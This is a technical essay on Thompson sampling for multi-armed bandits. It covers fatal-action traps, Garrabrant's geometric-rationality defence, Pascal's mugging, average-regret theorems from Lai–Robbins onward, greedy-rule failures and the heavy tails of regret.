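Thompson sampling takes some dangers into account, because it chooses the best action under a hypothesis by expected reward, which includes the full size of any possible loss. If the learner's only hypothesis were that the untried action is good with probability 0.1 and fatal otherwise, the expected reward of trying it would be too low, and the rule would never choose it. As with the lock, the overall probabilities are the same, and only the division into hypotheses has changed.

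A comment on *Musings on Exploration* argues that whether an environment contains a trap depends partly on how one organises one's uncertainty about it. In its example, action A leads to heaven with probability 0.7 and to hell with probability 0.3, while action B leads to each with probability 0.5. A learner with a single hypothesis containing those odds takes A. The same uncertainty can also be split into four hypotheses, one for each combination of where A and B lead with certainty. If the two outcomes are independent and the learner breaks ties evenly, Thompson sampling then takes B with probability 0.4, which raises the learner's chance of hell from 0.30 to 0.38.

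*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with both kinds of danger. One of two arms succeeds 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a safe world, nothing else happens. In a risky world, the 70% arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1000 at each play. The reported regrets imply that this chance is 1%. The learner doesn't know which arm is which or which kind of world it is in. Each risky hypothesis includes the −1000 reward, so the 30% arm is best under it.

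When 99% of worlds were risky and the prior matched, Thompson sampling suffered the catastrophe in 7.5% of runs. When the prior instead gave risky worlds a probability of only 1%, it did so in 64.5% of runs. The runs appear to have lasted 100 rounds, and playing the dangerous arm in every round would lead to the catastrophe 63% of the time, so the learner with the wrong prior had practically no protection. The greedy rule did better with the accurate prior, at 4%, and just as badly with the wrong one, at 65%. The simulation is small and the learner survives its losses, but the results support the distinction that Thompson sampling avoids a danger when the hypotheses it draws include that danger, but not otherwise.

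The learner must also look far enough ahead. Suppose that under one hypothesis an action pays 1 but kills the learner with probability 0.01 at each play. If the learner counts only the next round and values death at 0, this action is worth 0.99, compared with 0.5 for the safe one. Over 1,000 rounds, however, always taking it would earn about 99 on average, while always playing safe would earn 500.

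### Garrabrant's defence

Garrabrant would describe the persistence that kills the learner here as the rule's main virtue. *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) groups Thompson sampling with several other methods that tend to maximise a geometric average, which multiplies quantities where an ordinary average adds them. His essay *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* compares three ways of turning a set of hypotheses into an action.

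Garrabrant calls the first procedure AIXI, though he warns that it differs from the original proposal of that name. It averages each action's expected reward over all the hypotheses and takes the action with the highest average. Since his model counts only the current day's reward, this is the greedy rule. The second procedure, plurality, adds up the probabilities of the hypotheses under which each action is best, and takes the action with the highest total. Thompson sampling uses the same totals as the probabilities of taking each action. These probabilities maximise the geometric average, over the hypotheses, of the chance of taking the action that is best under each one.

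In the fatal case, let p be the probability of trying the action. A tenth of the votes favour trying it and nine tenths favour playing safe, so the quantity to maximise is p^0.1 × (1−p)^0.9. It equals 0.5 at p = 0.5, 0.63 at p = 0.01 and 0.72 at p = 0.1, which is the maximum. The general proof takes logarithms and sets the derivative to zero. It shows that each action's probability equals its share of the votes, which is probability matching again. At p = 0 the product is zero, because a geometric average is zero whenever any hypothesis with a share of the votes contributes zero. Under the other two procedures, p is 0 and the agent survives.

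*Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, an essay from 2025, derives the same result as a bargain among imaginary delegates, one for each arm. Each delegate wants its own arm chosen, and its bargaining power is the probability that its arm is the best. The size of a loss drops out because rewards determine only how much power each delegate has and are not themselves bargained over. Bargaining over rewards directly would give a different answer here, which is to play safe. If death counts as zero, any positive p loses more under the fatal hypothesis than it gains under the favourable one, after weighting by their probabilities. However, the essay warns that such bargains run into trouble with negative values, since two losses multiply to a positive number.

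Garrabrant argues for Thompson sampling with an example. Suppose one hypothesis is almost entirely right about the world but predicts that a certain action will get the learner eaten by wolves. If the prior gives that hypothesis enough weight, neither of the other procedures ever takes the action, so the prediction is never tested. The same thing happens to a greedy learner's low estimate of a good arm that started badly. Thompson sampling eventually takes the action and finds out whether the prediction is true.

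Unlike the ε-greedy rule, Thompson sampling explores less as it learns, and the share of rounds in which it explores falls to zero. Garrabrant sketches a proof for the case where the prior gives the truth some weight and the best action is always better than the others by at least a fixed amount. Each time the learner takes a wrong action, the hypotheses under which that action is best lose weight on average relative to the truth. For instance, if a false hypothesis gives an action a success rate of 0.8 and the true rate is 0.5, a success multiplies the hypothesis's odds relative to the truth by 1.6 and a failure multiplies them by 0.4, so one of each multiplies them by 0.64. Any hypothesis that keeps leading the learner to wrong actions therefore loses its influence.

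### If the wolves are real

The story assumes that the wolves do not exist. If the learner instead gives them a probability of 0.9, and being eaten is final, the story becomes the fatal case above. Until the learner first tries the risky action, its experience is the same whether or not there are wolves, so no rule can be bold only when there are none. Over 1,000 rounds, Thompson sampling earns about 495 more than a learner that always plays safe if there are no wolves, and about 495 less if there are, which the learner considers nine times as likely.

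Garrabrant could answer that he distrusts the learner's calculation. A prior may rate a safe action as dangerous for no good reason, and a learner that follows it will never discover the mistake. This is a real failure, and *Musings on Exploration*, which opposes forced exploration, acknowledges it. The essay argues that a false danger can mislead a learner for long only if nothing short of trying the action could expose it, and that such dangers should be rare and start with low probability. That is a judgement about the world, and it seems more plausible for physical hazards than for, say, other people's reactions.

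A learner that wrongly refuses loses 0.5 per round but can change its mind in any later round if new evidence turns up, while one that wrongly tries the fatal action has no later rounds. The wolves story leaves out this asymmetry because the learner in Garrabrant's model cares only about the current day's reward. A wolf attack in that model is one bad day, after which the learner goes on choosing, so his argument works as it does in the version of the case where a wrong try does little harm. He says that leaving out the long-term future rests on a substantial philosophical assumption, that the learner gets good feedback about what it wants, but feedback from a fatal action comes too late to use. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that a much more general version of the problem applies to any agent that explores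 enough to learn every computable environment.

### Pascal's mugging

Garrabrant also counts indifference to the size of rewards as an advantage. His example is Pascal's mugging, a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky named in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 simulated people unless paid five dollars. In this notation, even 3^^^3, which is far smaller, is a tower of more than seven trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The story is very improbable, but a short phrase can describe an enormous number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. An agent that multiplies the stakes by the probability will hand over the money.

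Bostrom (2009) gives a version with manageable figures in *Pascal's mugging*. The mugger wants a wallet worth one happy day and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, so his expected gain is 100 happy days minus the one he gives up. Because he values happy days without limit and has no aversion to risk, he hands over the wallet.

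Garrabrant makes the point about plurality voting, where a hypothesis gets votes in proportion to its probability, regardless of the reward it predicts. Thompson sampling also weights hypotheses by probability alone, so it hands over the wallet with a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, even if the mugger promises a billion times as many happy days. If a new mugger arrived every second, the learner would lose its first wallet after about 300 million years on average.

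Thompson sampling also ignores the size of the loss when the danger justifies caution. Suppose the untried action in the fatal case kills with probability 0.001 and otherwise gives a reward of 1 every round, with death worth −1,000,000. Over 1,000 rounds, trying it in the first round gives an average total reward of 0.999 × 1,000 − 0.001 × 1,000,000 = −1, compared with 500 for playing safe. Thompson sampling still takes the action in the first round with probability 0.999, because it samples the fatal possibility with probability only 0.001, and that probability would be the same if the loss were a billion times larger.

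Limiting the size of rewards would protect against the mugger without this side effect. If no outcome, good or bad, can count for more than a million days, the promise in Bostrom's story is worth at most a ten-billionth of a day, and even an agent that maximises expected reward keeps its wallet. The same agent still refuses the action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. Someone has to choose the limit, and the agent will treat all losses beyond it as equally bad. But Garrabrant's model already assumes bounded rewards, and with a modest bound, ignoring the size of losses adds very little protection against muggers.

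## Theorems about average regret

For ordinary bandit problems, where a bad result does little harm and the learner keeps playing, mathematicians have proved results that hold for every set of success rates, not just the one in a worked case. Most concern how fast expected regret, the average over many runs, grows with the number of rounds, T. Linear regret grows in proportion to T, as it does for a learner that has settled on the wrong arm. Logarithmic regret grows in proportion to ln T, which rises by only about 2.3 each time T becomes ten times larger.

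### The least regret possible

A learner cannot discover that an arm is bad without playing it, so some regret is unavoidable. Lai and Robbins worked out how much in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (1985). Their theorem applies to any rule whose expected regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T, even T^0.01, whatever the success rates are. This condition excludes rules such as "always play A", which has no regret if A is the best arm and linear regret otherwise.

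For a rule that meets this condition, the ratio of expected regret to ln T must in the long run be at least

Σ (μ* − μⱼ) / K(μⱼ, μ*).

Here μ* is the best arm's average reward, μⱼ is the average reward of arm j, and the sum runs over the inferior arms. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for arms that succeed or fail is

K(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1−p) × ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

K(p, q) measures how quickly data can correct a false belief about an arm. Suppose the arm's true success rate is p and someone suspects that it is q. Each play gives evidence for one rate or the other, and K(p, q) is the average evidence per play in favour of p, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they become easier to tell apart.

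If two arms have success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, K(0.4, 0.6) is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.081. The learner must therefore play the inferior arm about ln T/0.081 = 12.3 ln T times. Each of those plays lowers the expected reward by 0.2, so the regret is about 2.47 ln T. That comes to 85 plays and a regret of 17 over 1,000 rounds, and 170 plays and a regret of 34 over a million.

The proof compares two possible worlds. In one, the inferior arm B succeeds 40% of the time. In the other, B succeeds slightly more than 60% of the time and is the best arm. The learner can find out which world it is in only by playing B. After 85 plays of B in the 40% world, the results are typically about a thousand times as likely in that world as in the other. After about 40 plays, they are typically only about 26 times as likely, so a learner that always gave up on B after such results would sometimes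 do so in the other world too, where B is the best arm. If the chance of that mistake stays fixed as T grows, regret grows linearly. To keep the chance small enough, the learner must play B a number of times that grows with ln T.

In the earlier example of a good arm that starts badly, Thompson sampling's total regret levelled off at about 1.65. This does not contradict the theorem, because the learner was given the inferior arm's success rate at the start and did not need to pull that arm to estimate it.

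### Why an under-tried best arm gets another chance

Lai and Robbins also constructed rules that reach their bound, though these were hard to run. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) gave the first proof that Thompson sampling achieves logarithmic regret. The proof was difficult because Thompson sampling does not guarantee that a neglected arm will be played again soon. An upper-confidence rule gives such an arm a large bonus, which soon forces another play. Under Thompson sampling, an untried arm's draw is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an inferior arm with a well-known rate of 0.4 beats it 40% of the time, no matter how often the inferior arm has been played.

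For two arms, the proof considers the rounds after the learner has played the worse arm 24 ln T/Δ² times, where Δ is the gap between the two success rates. By then the worse arm's curve is so narrow that its draws are nearly always close to its true rate. The learner returns to the better arm as soon as the better arm's draw exceeds that rate. As with the good arm that started badly, the average wait is 1 divided by the chance of such a draw.

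In that example, the starts that caused long waits were rare enough to add little regret, and the same holds for any two arms. Let μ₁ be the best arm's success rate and μ₂ the inferior arm's. Each additional failure of the best arm at the start multiplies the average wait by 1/(1−μ₂) and the probability of such a start by 1−μ₁. The product of these factors is below 1 whenever μ₁ exceeds μ₂, and is two thirds for rates of 0.6 and 0.4. *An arm that the learner has seldom tried keeps a wide curve, which produces high draws often enough for the learner to try the arm again.* Records that mix successes and failures require a more delicate calculation, but the reason is the same.

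Agrawal and Goyal's bound for two arms is of order ln T/Δ + 1/Δ³. It establishes how fast regret grows but greatly overstates the amount. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the bound includes 120 ln T for the stage before the inferior arm's curve becomes narrow, which alone is nearly fifty times the Lai–Robbins figure. The corresponding bound for the original upper-confidence rule is 40 ln T plus a constant. With more arms, Agrawal and Goyal's bound is even looser, because arms the learner has not yet tried enough can interrupt its return to the best one, and the proof assumes the worst pattern of interruptions.

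Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, closed the gap for arms that succeed or fail. They proved that for any ε above zero, the expected regret is at most

(1+ε) × Σ Δⱼ × (ln T + ln ln T) / K(μⱼ, μ*) + C,

where Δⱼ = μ* − μⱼ and C depends on ε and the success rates but not on T. Since ln ln T becomes negligible beside ln T, and ε can be as small as one likes, this matches the Lai–Robbins bound. In the long run, no rule that meets their condition can do better.

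The hard part was showing that the learner seldom neglects the best arm. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that, for some power b between 0 and 1, the probability that the best arm has been played at most t^b times by round t has a finite sum over all rounds. If the best arm has been played so few times, there must have been a long stretch in which the learner never chose it. The arm's posterior curve stayed fixed throughout that stretch, so a long series of independent draws from the same curve must all have come out low, which is unlikely.

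*Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) proves the same bound more simply. Let p be the chance that the best arm's draw exceeds some threshold between the two arms' true rates. As long as the inferior arm's estimate and draw are close to its true rate, the chance of playing it is at most (1−p)/p times the chance of playing the best arm. This ratio is about 1.8 when p is 0.36 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The learner therefore cannot keep playing the inferior arm without also playing the best one, and playing the best one pushes p towards 1. *MINTS* (2026) borrows from this method to analyse a new variant of Thompson sampling.

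Agrawal and Goyal's second proof also gives a bound of order √(NT ln T) for N arms, which does not depend on the gaps. This is useful because the Lai–Robbins formula describes only the long run. With success rates of 0.500 and 0.501, the formula gives a regret of 500 ln T, or about 3,450 for 1,000 rounds, although always playing the worse arm would give a regret of only 1. The gap-free bound also holds for close arms and short runs. It is nearly the best possible, since every rule has a regret of order √(NT) on some problem.

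### Regret as the price of information

Russo and Van Roy took a different approach in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*. They measured the learner's uncertainty about which arm is best by its entropy,

H = −Σ pₐ × ln pₐ,

where pₐ is the probability that arm a is the best. Entropy is zero when the learner is certain and largest when all arms are equally probable, which for ten arms gives ln 10 = 2.30. If the learner thinks one arm is best with probability 0.91 and gives the other nine 0.01 each, the entropy is only 0.50.

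Each result is expected to lower this entropy by some amount, which is the information the learner expects to gain about the best arm. The information ratio for a round is

Γ = (expected regret in that round)² / (expected information gained in that round).

Russo and colleagues describe the information ratio as roughly the reward given up per bit of information about the best arm. A small ratio means the learner gives up much reward only when the expected information gain is large.

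Suppose one of two arms always pays 1, the other always pays 0, and the learner considers each equally likely to be the better arm. Thompson sampling picks each with probability 0.5, so its expected regret on the first pull is 0.5. The first reward reveals which arm is better, which provides ln 2 = 0.693 nats of information. The ratio of squared expected regret to information gained is therefore 0.25/0.693 = 0.36.

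A limit on the ratio gives a limit on the total regret. By definition, the expected regret in a round is √(Γ × I), where I is the expected information. If Γ never exceeds some number G, the regret over T rounds is at most √G times the sum of the T values of √I. For a given total amount of information, that sum is largest when every round contributes equally, so it is at most √(T × total information). Finally, the expected total cannot exceed H, because the learner cannot remove more uncertainty than it had at the start. Putting these together,

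expected regret ≤ √(G × H × T).

The remaining step is to find G, which relies on probability matching. An arm adds to the expected regret only as much as learning that it is the best arm would raise its expected reward. If that increase is large, the arm's results must look quite different when it is the best arm, so playing it is informative. Thompson sampling plays each arm with exactly the probability that it is the best, given the results so far, so the proof can match the regret from each arm with the information from it. When rewards vary by at most 1, the ratio is at most N/2 for N arms.

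With ten equally promising arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is √(5 × 2.30 × 10,000), or 339. For the learner that is already 91% sure, it is 158. The earlier bounds cannot reflect such knowledge because they assume the learner starts with the same flat curve for every arm.

The bound also improves when results from one arm give information about others. If one result reveals the reward every arm would have given, the ratio is at most 1/2, however many arms there are. If each arm's average reward is a weighted sum of d unknown quantities, the ratio is at most d/2. For a commuter choosing among 184,756 routes, d is the number of roads, and the entropy is only 12.1 even if the commuter has no idea which route is best. When there are too many possibilities for even this bound to be useful, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) shows that learning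 a "blurry" version of the truth, which takes far less information, is enough for low regret.

Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, removed the entropy from the bound for separate arms. They proved that regret, averaged over the prior, is at most 14√(NT) for any prior, and that for some prior no algorithm can get below √(NT)/20. The two bounds grow at the same rate but differ by a factor of 280. For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the upper bound is 4,427, much weaker than Russo and Van Roy's 339.

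### Averages over the prior, and bad priors

Russo and Van Roy's theorem bounds regret averaged over worlds drawn from the learner's prior, but the learner faces only one of those worlds. If the prior gave that world a probability of 0.01, an average regret of 339 would allow a regret of up to 33,900 there. That is more than anyone can lose in 10,000 rounds, so the theorem would guarantee nothing about that world. Agrawal and Goyal, and Kaufmann and colleagues, instead bound the regret for each set of success rates separately. They can do so because a flat prior for every arm rules out no success rate.

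Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, derived how regret depends on the prior in a special but representative case. If the prior gives the true hypothesis a small probability p, the worst-case regret is of order √(T/p). If p is close to 1, it is of order √((1−p)T). They also proved matching lower bounds, so these rates are exact up to constant factors. Ignoring those constants, the worst-case regret is 10√T for p = 0.01 and 0.1√T for p = 0.99, a hundredfold difference. Thompson sampling can recover from a poor prior in an ordinary bandit problem, but recovery takes longer the smaller p is. If p is zero, it never recovers, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

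The proofs also assume that the learner draws from the exact posterior, but in complicated problems it has to use an approximation. By the argument about waiting times, if the approximate curve for the best arm stops short of its rival's success rate, the learner will never try the best arm again. In the extreme case, an approximation that shrinks every curve to its average turns Thompson sampling into the greedy rule.

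Even in a single world with a good prior, expected regret is an average over random outcomes, so it can still be low when rare runs have very large losses. Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, point out that most analyses of one widely used version of Thompson sampling cover only expected regret.

### When greedy rules fail, and when they don't

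*The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) considers three cases for a greedy learner that tries every arm once and then plays the arm with the highest raw success frequency. If every arm fails at first, the learner keeps trying them until one succeeds. If exactly one arm succeeds, the learner plays it forever, since the others have an estimate of zero. If several succeed, it permanently discards those that failed and chooses among the rest.

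With success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the probability that the better arm fails and the worse one succeeds is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The greedy rule therefore loses at least 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032 per round on average, and it can also go wrong in other ways.

| Rounds | Lai–Robbins regret | Greedy regret, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 23 | 320 |
| 1,000,000 | 34 | 32,000 |

For learners that know something about how the arms' rewards are related, Slivkins and colleagues determine exactly when the greedy rule succeeds, provided the list of hypotheses is finite. Greedy regret is linear if the truth has a decoy, the kind of false hypothesis described earlier, and at most logarithmic otherwise. Without a decoy, the greedy rule succeeds because the problem is easy. Learning an inferior arm's average reward is enough to show that it is inferior, so any sensible algorithm also succeeds.

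They find that almost every problem has decoys when rewards depend on the arms in a linear way, or when the learner knows only that similar arms have similar rewards. However, regret can be linear even when the chance of getting stuck is very small. Their general proof guarantees that this chance is at least roughly e^(−N/g²), where g is the smallest difference between the decoy and another hypothesis on any arm where they disagree. With ten arms and g = 0.1, that is e^(−1000), even before allowing for an unknown constant in the exponent. The actual chance can be much higher, as the 16% above shows, but the theorem alone does not prove that a greedy rule will fail in practice.

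A little self-interested exploration does not necessarily help. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) studies agents who each follow a policy for an episode of several rounds. It proves that they too can give up on a good arm after a few plays, and that this leads to linear regret on average over the prior.

One exception is a problem with many good arms. Slivkins and colleagues cite results showing that greedy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, when the arms' average rewards are spread evenly and there are many more than √T arms. With 10,000 rounds and 1,000 arms, for instance, about 50 arms have success rates above 0.95. A greedy learner will wrongly discard some of these, but it needs to keep only one to do well.

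Another exception arises when the learner sees information about each case, such as a patient's age and test results, before it chooses. If the cases vary enough and rewards depend linearly on this information, a treatment that looks poor for most patients still looks best for some, so the greedy rule keeps giving it to them and learning about it. Slivkins and colleagues show that the greedy rule can fail when the information varies in too few ways. It also fails for almost all problems where the learner knows only that similar cases have similar rewards.

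A greedy algorithm can also benefit from another algorithm's exploration. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) studies experiments that compare two algorithms while both learn from the same pool of data. It proves that a greedy algorithm's regret can then stay below a fixed limit, because the other algorithm tests the arms that the greedy one neglects. A company that ran such a test might conclude that the greedy algorithm was better, and then see it get stuck on an inferior arm once it ran alone.

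### Choices with many parts

Thompson sampling also performs badly on some ordinary problems. *On the Suboptimality of Thompson Sampling in High Dimensions* (Zhang and Combes, 2021) analyses a choice between two paths that share no links. Each path has m links, each link either succeeds or fails, and the reward is the number of successes on the chosen path. The learner sees the result for each link on that path, and it starts with a uniform prior over every link's chance of success.

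Suppose m = 10, links on the good path always succeed, and links on the bad path succeed 90% of the time. A learner that starts on the bad path and stays there for a while learns that the path earns about 9, but it still has a flat curve for each of the ten links on the good path. To choose the good path, it needs ten draws between 0 and 1 that add up to more than about 9, which has a chance of 1 in 3.6 million. With 20 links and the same difference of 1 between the paths' total rewards, the chance is about 1 in 2.4 billion billion.

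The key step in the earlier proofs fails here. Each untried link keeps a wide curve, but when the learner adds many independent draws, the high and low ones largely cancel, so the total stays close to 5 and the learner behaves almost like a greedy one. Zhang and Combes prove that the regret grows exponentially with m. In some of their examples, Thompson sampling does worse than choosing at random for any realistic number of rounds. Forcing a fixed number of trials at the start solves the problem only if the learner knows the gap in advance. But some upper-confidence rules avoid the exponential growth.

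This is consistent with Russo and Van Roy's theorem, which gives a modest bound for such problems, because the theorem bounds regret averaged over the prior. Under flat curves, the probability that all 20 links in the ten-link example have success rates of at least 0.9 is 10^(−20), so such cases hardly affect the average. But most links in real networks may well be reliable, in which case a designer who chose flat curves for convenience would have chosen a very bad prior.

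Zhang and Combes (2024), in *Thompson Sampling For Combinatorial Bandits*, replaced the beta curves with bell curves, widened them by an amount that depends on the size of the choice, and proved that this removes the exponential term. A learner that knows each link can only succeed or fail, and uses the correct form of posterior, can therefore do exponentially worse than one that ignores this knowledge. The correct posterior accurately summarizes what the learner believes, but drawing from it does not guarantee the right amount of exploration.

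*Optimal Exploration of New Products under Assortment Decisions* (2026) proves that Thompson sampling can be arbitrarily far from optimal when a seller chooses a group of new products to show customers.

### What the proofs take for granted

All the favourable proofs for Thompson sampling assume that the learner can try every arm again under the same conditions and that the loss from a single play is limited. Agrawal and Goyal assume rewards between 0 and 1, and Russo and Van Roy assume rewards that vary by at most 1, though their result extends to some unbounded rewards. The waiting-time argument holds only if there is a next round and the best arm is still available and unchanged in it.

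Thompson sampling was tested on a choice between a safe action and a risky one, first with a bad result counted as an ordinary failure and then with a bad result being fatal. In the first case it earned 549.1 over 1,000 rounds. Someone who knew the truth would have earned 550 on average, so the regret was 0.9. Russo and Van Roy's bound for this problem, with two arms and an entropy of 0.325, is √(1 × 0.325 × 1,000), or 18. In the fatal case it earned 104, and its regret was 446, about 25 times the bound. The theorem does not cover that case, because a problem in which one action removes all later rewards is not a bandit problem. Results for such problems need the extra condition that the learner can recover from its mistakes.

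By the Lai–Robbins theorem, a rule can have low regret for every set of success rates only if it keeps playing arms that look bad, and the number of those plays must grow without limit as the run gets longer. In an ordinary bandit problem with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, these plays add up to a regret of 34 over a million rounds. If one of the arms that looks bad is fatal, a rule that meets this requirement will eventually play it.

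## Theorems about rare runs with very large losses

Average regret can be low even when a few runs are disastrous. Suppose two arms have normally distributed rewards with variance 1, and the better arm's mean is higher by 0.1. Over a million rounds, a learner that settles on the worse arm loses up to 100,000. If one run in a thousand lost that much and the others lost nothing, the average regret would be 100. A learner that lost 100 in every run would have the same average, so the same bound on expected regret would hold for both.

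Fan and Glynn (2022) prove in *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms* that in long runs the regret of Thompson sampling is nearly always close to (2/Δ) × ln T, where Δ is the gap between the arms. In this problem that is 20 × 13.8, or 276. Regret varies around this figure in a bell curve with variance 8 ln T/Δ², which gives a standard deviation of about 105, so roughly 95% of runs should lose between 70 and 480. The chance of losing more than 50,000 is far larger than this bell curve predicts. Extended to losses that extreme, the curve would give a probability with more than 48,000 zeros after the decimal point.

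### A probability that falls like 1/x

Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study all rules that reach the Lai–Robbins bound, including Thompson sampling. They prove that, for many kinds of reward, the probability of regret above x is roughly 1/x when x is between any fixed power of T, such as √T, and a fixed fraction of T. A loss ten times larger is therefore only about ten times rarer. "Roughly" means that the logarithm of the probability, divided by ln x, approaches −1 as the run gets longer. The theorem does not determine constant factors, so it does not give an exact probability for a run of a million rounds.

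The upper bound in this result follows directly from Markov's inequality, which says that a quantity that is never negative and has average m exceeds x with probability at most m/x. With an average loss of 276, at most one run in 181 can lose more than 50,000. The result also shows, more surprisingly, that the best rules nearly reach this bound, at least on a logarithmic scale.

These runs add little to the average regret. If the 1/x law held exactly, runs that lose between 1,000 and 10,000 would add 2.3 to the average, and runs that lose between 10,000 and 100,000 would add another 2.3.

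### How the learner settles on the wrong arm

In the earlier example of a good arm that starts badly, each doubling of the wait required a start that was one-fifth as likely, so the chance of a wait longer than x fell like x^(−2.32). With bell-curve rewards, this chance falls more slowly.

Suppose the best arm's first n rewards average h less than the other arm's true average. The learner then plays the other arm and soon has an accurate estimate of its average. In each round, the best arm's draw exceeds the other's with probability about e^(−nh²/2). For the best arm to stay neglected for T rounds, this probability must be about 1/T, which requires n = 2 ln T/h². The best arm's true average is h + 0.1 above the average of its early rewards, so the chance of such a start is about e^(−n(h+0.1)²/2), which equals T raised to the power −((h+0.1)/h)².

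| Early shortfall h | Plays of the best arm | Chance of such a start (T = 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,763 | 1 in 10^24 |
| 0.5 | 111 | 1 in 440 million |
| 1 | 28 | 1 in 18 million |
| 2 | 7 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 2 | 1 in 2 million |

These figures leave out constant factors, but they show that a very large loss most likely comes from a few terrible results at the start. The worse those results are, the closer the chance comes to 1/T.

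The opposite mistake, overrating the worse arm, rarely causes very large regret. The learner would keep playing that arm, so the mistake would last only if the arm kept giving unusually high rewards for a large part of the run, and the probability of that falls exponentially with T. Fan and Glynn prove that in runs with very large regret, the learner's estimate of the worse arm is almost always accurate. The learner's error is therefore to underrate the best arm, which is also how greedy learners get stuck on a worse one.

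A run settles on the third-best arm only if both better arms start badly. Fan and Glynn find that, for an upper-confidence rule with bell-curve rewards, the probability of such a run falls roughly as 1/x². The heaviest part of the tail comes from runs that settle on the second-best arm.

### The proof by two worlds

The general proof uses a change of measure, which means calculating a probability in one world from what happens in another. It resembles the Lai–Robbins argument described earlier. Arm 1 is the best arm in the true world, and the other world is identical except that arm 1 is much worse than arm 2.

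In the other world, a learner that reaches the Lai–Robbins bound plays arm 1 only about ln T/K(z, μ₂) times, where z is arm 1's average reward there, μ₂ is arm 2's average, and K is the divergence defined in the previous section. It plays arm 2, the better arm in that world, in nearly all the remaining rounds.

The few results from arm 1 can also occur in the true world, where arm 1's average is μ₁. They are less likely there, because each play of arm 1 multiplies their relative probability by about e^(−K(z, μ₁)). Over all the plays of arm 1, the product is about T^(−K(z, μ₁)/K(z, μ₂)). A learner that sees those results acts as it would in the other world, because it has no other information. In the true world, it therefore spends almost the whole run on the wrong arm with at least about that probability. The final step is to choose the z that maximizes this probability.

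### Which rewards have lighter tails

The 1/x law requires that, for any two averages μ₁ and μ₂, some choice of z brings the ratio K(z, μ₁)/K(z, μ₂) as close to 1 as one likes. Fan and Glynn call this condition discrimination equivalence. Under it, for some very bad z, results from an arm with average z are almost as strong evidence against μ₂ as against μ₁. Bell-curve rewards meet the condition, as do most other families of continuous rewards.

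Success-or-failure rewards give a lighter tail than the 1/x law, because an arm can do no worse than fail every time. Suppose the best arm succeeds at a rate of 0.6 and the other at 0.4. After n failures in a row, the best arm's draw beats 0.4 with probability of about 0.6^n, so it takes about 27 failures to make the wait for its next play a million rounds. The chance of 27 failures in a row is 0.4^27, or about 1 in 55 billion. In general, the chance of a wait longer than x falls like x^(−1.79), where 1.79 is ln 0.4/ln 0.6, so the tail is still a power of x. With success rates of 0.42 and 0.40, the exponent is −1.07, which is nearly the 1/x law.

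Fan and Glynn's lower bound on the probability of large losses covers all rules that reach the Lai–Robbins bound. When the 1/x law does not apply, it is harder to prove a matching upper bound, which would show that the tail is no heavier. Fan and Glynn prove one for an upper-confidence rule whose bonus depends on K. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends such upper bounds to much wider classes, including all rewards within a known range and some rewards prone to extreme values. For rewards that take finitely many values, its upper bound matches the lower bound exactly. These results also concern an upper-confidence algorithm, so they do not show that Thompson sampling's tail is equally light for these classes.

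### Squared losses

Someone who fears large losses might judge a rule by its average squared regret. Fan and Glynn prove that, under the 1/x law, the average of regret raised to any power p above 1 grows at least about as fast as T^(p−1). Average squared regret is the case p = 2, so it grows at least about as fast as T, although typical regret grows only with ln T.

The effect can take a long time to appear. Suppose the chance of losing 0.1 × T over T rounds is 1/T. At a million rounds, the runs with this loss add 10,000 to the average squared regret, while typical runs add about 87,000. At 100 million rounds, the rare runs add 1,000,000 and the typical ones about 150,000.

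### When the reward model is wrong

Few people who run a website would worry about a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100,000. The danger is much more serious when the learner's assumptions about the rewards are slightly wrong.

Suppose an upper-confidence rule assumes that rewards have variance 1, but the true variance is v. Fan and Glynn prove that the tail then falls like x^(−1/v), and note that the same holds for Thompson sampling with bell-curve priors. When v is above 1, the rule underestimates the noise, so a few bad results can make it abandon a good arm too soon. If v is 4, the chance of settling on the wrong arm for a million rounds is of order 10^(−1.5), or about 3%, instead of one in a million. Those runs alone would add about 3,000 to the average regret. A typical run would still lose only about 276, so a few successful trials would not reveal the problem.

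A learner can also use the right variance but wrongly treat results as independent. Fan and Glynn consider an arm that succeeds 80% of the time overall but in streaks, with an 87.5% chance of success after a success and 50% after a failure. The second-best arm's success rate is 10 percentage points lower. An upper-confidence rule that assumes independence has an exponent of −0.58 in this case, compared with −1.34 when the results really are independent. Any exponent above −1 makes average regret grow as a power of T.

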